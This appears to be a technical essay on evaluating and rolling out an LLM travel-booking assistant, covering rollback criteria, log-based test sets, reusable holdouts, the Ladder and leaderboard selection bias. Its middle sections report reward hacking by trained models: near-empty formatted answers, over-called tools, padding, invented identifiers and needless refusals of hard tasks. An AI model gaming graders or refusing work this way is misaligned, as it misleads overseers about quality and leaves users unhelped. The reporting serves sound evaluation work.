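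Before the rollout begins, the company should write down the conditions for stopping it and name a person with the authority to do so. One wrongly changed booking might be enough to stop the rollout, while a rise in hand-offs might have to exceed five points. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds leaked data and abnormal patterns of tool calls as triggers for automatic rollback. Code checks from the test set can also run on live replies, and Commey recommends investigating when the two sets of results diverge.

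Both versions should run during the same weeks because, as *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes, traffic can shift while a team is comparing versions. A team that compares the new assistant's results from this week with the old one's from last month could blame the prompt for a problem caused by an airline strike. The new version should also stay fixed during the rollout. If someone adds a rule to the prompt halfway through, the rollout should start again, because the changed version hasn't passed the tests.

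Restoring the old version stops new mistakes but doesn't undo those already made. If the assistant has put the wrong name on 30 tickets, someone has to find and correct all 30 before the passengers reach the airport. The company therefore needs a record of which version handled each conversation and what it changed.

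## Keeping a log-based test set from being gamed or going stale

A test set drawn from production logs at first resembles live traffic. Once a team uses the set's score to decide which versions to release, people and training software begin to optimise for that score. Meanwhile, customers start asking for other things. The team therefore has to limit its use of the set and keep replacing the cases, while still being able to compare this year's product with last year's.

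### Shortcuts at T-Tech and Shopify

Gaming is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where software tries thousands of answers against the same grader. T-Tech chose three areas for improvement from its production error analysis, then trained a separate copy of its model for each, with its own reward. Tsymboi and colleagues report that each copy learned its own shortcut.

One copy of the model was rewarded when small programs confirmed that its answer met the formatting instructions. It began to write almost nothing. One prompt required an acrostic spelling "EXAMPLE" and asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five Americans has them. The model printed the seven letters, one per line, and never gave the answer, 50.

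T-Tech fixed this by also using a reward model to score each answer's general quality. An answer that passes the format checks now gains a point if its quality score is higher than the average for eight answers to the same prompt from a much larger model, and loses half a point if it isn't. With this change, the copy's score on a Russian instruction-following test rose from 0.787 to 0.827. Its overall quality score on T-Tech's in-house test fell only from 66.0 to 64.3, so its answers were no longer empty.

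The copy trained to use tools earned its reward for making exactly the right tool call, or for writing text when no call was needed. When in doubt, it called a tool. Tsymboi and colleagues kept this reward and changed the training examples. For some requests, they removed the tool needed to answer and made a refusal the correct reply. These examples make up 2% of the final mix, but in a separate check, adding them raised the share of cases in which the model correctly made no tool call from 78.3% to 88.5%. The researchers had also tried splitting the reward into parts for format, syntax and meaning, but found that this gave the model more ways to exploit it.

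The last copy was trained for general quality with a reward model that gave long answers higher scores, and it began to generate extra questions and answer them. T-Tech added a penalty for answers longer than the larger model's answer to the same request, and made the penalty for drifting from the starting model ten times stronger. In trials on a smaller model, answers then averaged 1,220 tokens and scored 86.0 on a chat benchmark, compared with 2,064 tokens and 85.1 under an earlier training method. Without the stronger drift penalty, the reward had kept rising while benchmark scores stayed flat.

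T-Tech retrained the reward model partly on preferences from its internal traffic, but this didn't help. Answers on the in-house test grew from 286 to 362 tokens, and the score fell from 70.7 to 68.6.

Shopify trained Sidekick's models against syntax checks and LLM judges calibrated against its experts, but the models still learned to exploit weaknesses in the grading. They explained why they couldn't help instead of attempting hard tasks, invented identifiers, and used customer tags as a catch-all. For example, when asked for customers whose status was enabled, a model wrote a valid query that found the wrong customers, because it searched for the tag "enabled" instead of checking the account-status field.

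Shopify updated its checks and judges to recognise these tricks. The accuracy of syntax validation rose from about 93% to 99%, and the judges' average correlation, presumably with human grades, rose from 0.66 to 0.75. After these changes, conversations were about as good as those from a model trained on examples without reinforcement learning, so the changes mainly undid damage. A judge can agree with experts on ordinary replies and still fail on the odd replies that training produces, because no expert has labelled any of them. People should regrade a sample of the highest-scoring replies after each round of training.

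Shopify has also had the opposite problem. A later Shopify article describes training its customer-search model on tens of thousands of logged requests, all of them successes. When a merchant asked for customers who are doctors, which Shopify doesn't record, the model wrote a query that matched nobody. The merchant could easily conclude that no doctors shopped there. Shopify's training metrics didn't reveal this failure. After the company added examples of correct refusals, the model refused correctly 86.3% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 4.6%. Anthropic's warning about one-sided tests applies here too, so the test set needs requests the model should refuse as well as requests it should attempt.

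### How each look uses up a test set

The travel company edits prompts by hand, which is slower than reinforcement learning, but the team still learns something about the particular test cases from every score. A score out of 200 can take 201 values, so there are about 10²³ possible sequences of ten scores, and each could lead the team to write a different next prompt.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows why the number of possible histories matters. Suppose a version written without knowledge of the cases has a small chance, β, of getting a badly misleading score. If earlier results could have formed N different histories, a version written in response to them can have a chance as high as N × β. Ten pass-or-fail results can form 1,024 histories, but only 11 if at most one result is a failure. Coarse results that mostly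 confirm what the team expected therefore reveal very little about the cases.

Their experiment shows how a procedure that looks careful can overstate accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no method could be expected to beat 50% on new data. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%, because the analyst had already used that set to choose the attributes.

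The ImageNet results suggest that ordinary work rarely goes this badly. One explanation is that people who check only whether a new version clearly beats the old one learn little about individual cases. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines a related idea with AI research agents. One agent uses a validation set to search for improvements, then passes a short prompt to another agent that has the training data but not the validation set, code or transcript. Gains that depend on quirks of the validation cases should disappear in the handover. The travel company could try this by having an engineer who has never read the test cases rewrite the prompt from a two-sentence note.

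The risk is higher when software does the editing. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) found that when leading language models searched for better programs under selection pressure, they exploited their benchmark without being prompted to cheat. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* showed that giving agents access to the validation data could push them into overfitting.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

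Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, a program that controls the team's access to its held-out cases. When the team submits a version, the program compares that version's scores on the open and held-out cases. If the two are close, it returns the open score, which the team already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added. The program stops answering after it has returned a fixed number of these noisy scores.

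Until then, the method guarantees that every answer is probably close to the true success rate, however the team uses earlier answers. The number of versions a team can check grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, as long as few of those versions overfit.

The method requires added noise, a budget, and a very large test set. Under the formula from Dwork and colleagues, keeping 100 answers within five points of the truth with 95% confidence takes about 5.5 million held-out cases, even with a budget of one. A standard bound for 100 versions fixed in advance requires about 1,660. Dwork and colleagues don't intend their constants for direct use, and in their experiments looser settings prevented overfitting with 10,000 cases, which is still far more than most product teams have.

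*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler method, designed for machine learning competitions in which entrants submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard. The method releases a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score.

In the version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. For the travel company's prompt that changes 16 of 200 results, the margin is about two points. If the prompt fixes 11 results and breaks 5, the gain is three points and the team gets a new score. If it fixes 9 and breaks 7, the gain is one point and the team gets the old score back.

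With k submissions, n cases and scores between 0 and 1, the Ladder's error is at most about (log k / n)^(1/3), up to a constant factor. When a leaderboard publishes every score, the error can grow like √(k/n). Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack that submits random answers, keeps those that score above 0.5, and takes a majority vote. On a conventional leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, the result looked much better than chance, while the Ladder's estimate stayed within the range expected by chance. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest, where little overfitting had occurred, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking.

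The Ladder hides useful information, though, because it gives the same response whether a version is slightly better, no different or much worse. Its guarantee is also weak for small sets. For 100 versions on 200 cases, the error bound is 0.28 before multiplying by the constant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten teams sharing one set would need about ten times as many.

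Neither method helps with missing intents or changing traffic. If customers have changed since the spring, even a perfectly protected test set gives an accurate estimate of success only on spring traffic.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Regressional Goodhart inflates the score of whichever version comes out best, even if nobody has studied the test cases. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote for one of two answers from unnamed models and the votes determine each model's rating.

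In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. According to the paper's later conference abstract, the one model Meta then made public ranked second. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

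Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to measure the effect of luck. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated testing multiple variants, but their figures conflict. The text gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 points from testing ten.

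The site's operators dispute much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They point out that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ, and that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. They estimate that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this bias fades as new votes arrive. They also argue that any provider may test variants, and that helping companies find their best model is good.

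LMArena is right that the gap between the identical copies was noise, but a company exploits such noise when it publishes only its best result. The copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good models would score about 21 points above its true level, on average. More votes would shrink this overestimate, which fits LMArena's lower estimate.

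A company's own test set gets no new votes, so the luck that helped a variant win stays in its score until someone tests that variant on new cases. The travel company can choose among twenty prompts on one set of cases and report the winner's score on another. Similarly, LMArena has promised that if a provider tests more than ten variants at once, the site will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes.

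Singh and colleagues also trained models on increasing shares of Arena conversations. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an LLM judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes on the site. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on this kind of data. The travel company's whole aim is to get better at its own customers' requests, so training on logs is fine as long as the test cases stay out of the training data.

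### Three test sets

No single set can catch old faults, estimate live success and stay unspoiled, so it helps to keep three.

| | Regression set | Representative set | Sealed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Past failures and cases written from firm rules | A random sample of recent requests | A random sample from the same weeks |
| Who may read it | The whole team | The whole team | One person outside the team |
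| When to run it | Every change | Every change that passes the regression set | Major releases only |
| What the score means | Whether old faults have returned | An estimate of live success | Whether gains hold on cases nobody tuned for |
| Renewal | Grows, with cases retired one by one | Redrawn on a schedule | Replaced once the team has read it |

The team shouldn't average the three scores. A good assistant passes nearly all of its regression set because the team has fixed those faults, so including that score would raise the average without measuring performance on live traffic.

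The travel company could draw 800 requests at random and split them into a representative set of 400 and a sealed set of 400. Each customer's conversations should all go into the same set, since people repeat themselves. T-Tech removes exact copies and requests built from the same template when it separates test cases from training data, and the same precaution makes sense here.

Suppose that after three months the assistant scores 92% on the representative set, 87% on the sealed set and 81% on a fresh sample of 400 recent requests, all run through the same setup. Because the representative and sealed sets started out equivalent, the five-point gap between them comes from tuning. The six-point gap between the sealed set and the fresh sample comes from changes in what customers ask. Each gap has a margin of error of four or five points, so the company should rely more on its direction than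 its exact size.

Keeping some tests out of every decision also makes a gain easier to believe. When T-Tech trained its model to use tools, it chose settings using one benchmark, BFCL, and didn't use two others, AceBench and τ²-bench, for any decisions. The model gained 10.1 points on the English version of BFCL, 18.4 on AceBench and 6.7 on τ²-bench, so the improvement can't come only from picking settings that suited BFCL.

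The person who holds the sealed set should report only pass or fail, using a threshold chosen in advance. When a version fails, the team should look for the same fault in recent logs before reading the sealed cases, because cases it has read can no longer serve as a sealed test. If it does read them, it can move them into the other sets and draw a new sealed sample.

The sealed set also has to stay off the public web. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that some base models, which are trained only to predict text, can reproduce complete questions and reference answers from public benchmarks. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked examples, some scores dropped substantially and the ranking of models changed.

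### How often to refresh

The refresh interval depends on how fast traffic changes and how much lost coverage a team will accept. The travel company's coverage fell from 82% to 70% in six months, or two points a month. If it can accept a loss of five points, it should redraw the representative set about every ten weeks.

T-Tech uses monthly samples to match its production cycle. When it compared two separate periods, no task type's share of traffic had changed by more than about three percentage points. The mix looks stable across the six broad types T-Tech used, but individual intents within them may have changed more. Cursor refreshes its coding benchmark every few months to follow changes in how developers use agents.

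A test set needs an early refresh after some changes, such as a new service, a new market or a new model that attracts different requests. It also needs one after heavy use. For example, if a team has run an automatic prompt optimiser against the set for a week, the cases may no longer be a reliable test, even though traffic hasn't changed.

Each redraw of the test set will include fewer of the requests that customers have given up making, such as the travel company's pet bookings. Shopify trains each new version partly on traffic from the last one, so what the last version could do also shapes the new training data. Cases for these abandoned requests belong in the regression set, where a redraw won't remove them.

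### Keeping scores comparable

When a team changes its test set, the score will usually change even if the product doesn't. Suppose the current assistant scores 94% on the old set and 86% on the new one. If the next version scores 89% on the new set, a chart of the reported scores would show a five-point fall, even though the new version scored three points higher than the current one on the same test.

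The company should rerun the versions it wants to compare on the new set, and label every published score with the set it comes from. Adding eight points to every new score would not make it comparable with the old ones, because the difference between the two sets can vary by version. The version from before the tuning, for example, might score 78% on the old set and 76% on the new one, a difference of only two points.

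The comparison requires old versions that still run, so the company should save each release's prompt, tools and settings, and run the comparison before its supplier withdraws the model. It must also use the same grader for both sets.

Replacing a quarter of the cases at a time is less disruptive. Consecutive editions then share three quarters of their cases, which the team can use to compare versions. However, the shared cases are also the ones the team has tuned against most.

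### Retiring cases and spotting an old set

The team should remove a case when the company no longer offers the service or has changed the policy behind the expected answer, or when the case's wording has ended up in the prompt or the training data. If every version passes a case, the team can run it less often in the regression set, unless a failure would be serious. The case has to stay in the representative set, though, because easy requests are part of live traffic and removing them would make the score too low.

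When every version fails a case, the test itself may be wrong, so the case is worth reading before anyone tries to fix the failure. Cursor reports that OpenAI stopped publishing results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, after finding that nearly 60% of the unsolved problems had flawed tests and that leading models could reproduce reference solutions from memory. As scores approach the maximum, flawed tests may cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

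Several signs suggest that a whole set has aged:

- Test scores and users' opinions stop moving together. Cursor built its own benchmark after its team noticed this with public ones, according to Anthropic.
- Nearly every version scores close to the maximum, so the set can no longer separate good changes from bad ones.
- More live requests match no test case, or the estimated share of unseen intents rises.
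- The score climbs while some other property of the answers changes sharply. At T-Tech, average length collapsed as the formatting reward rose.
- Engineers know individual cases by heart, or the prompt contains names and dates from them.

### A stable yardstick or a current one

Redrawing the test set every ten weeks can show how well the assistant serves customers now, but scores from before and after a redraw aren't directly comparable. A fixed set avoids that problem and can show whether the assistant has improved at what customers wanted last year. The current set matters more for day-to-day releases, since a long record of comparable scores is of little use if it covers requests people no longer make.

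A stable set matters more when someone has to judge progress over years, or when a slow decline could do serious harm. The travel company can get most of this benefit with little work by archiving one representative set a year, with its copy of the booking system, and running it twice a year without using it for any decision in between. If the score on the archived set holds steady while the score on the current set falls, customers' requests have probably become harder. If both scores fall, the assistant has got worse at something it used to do.
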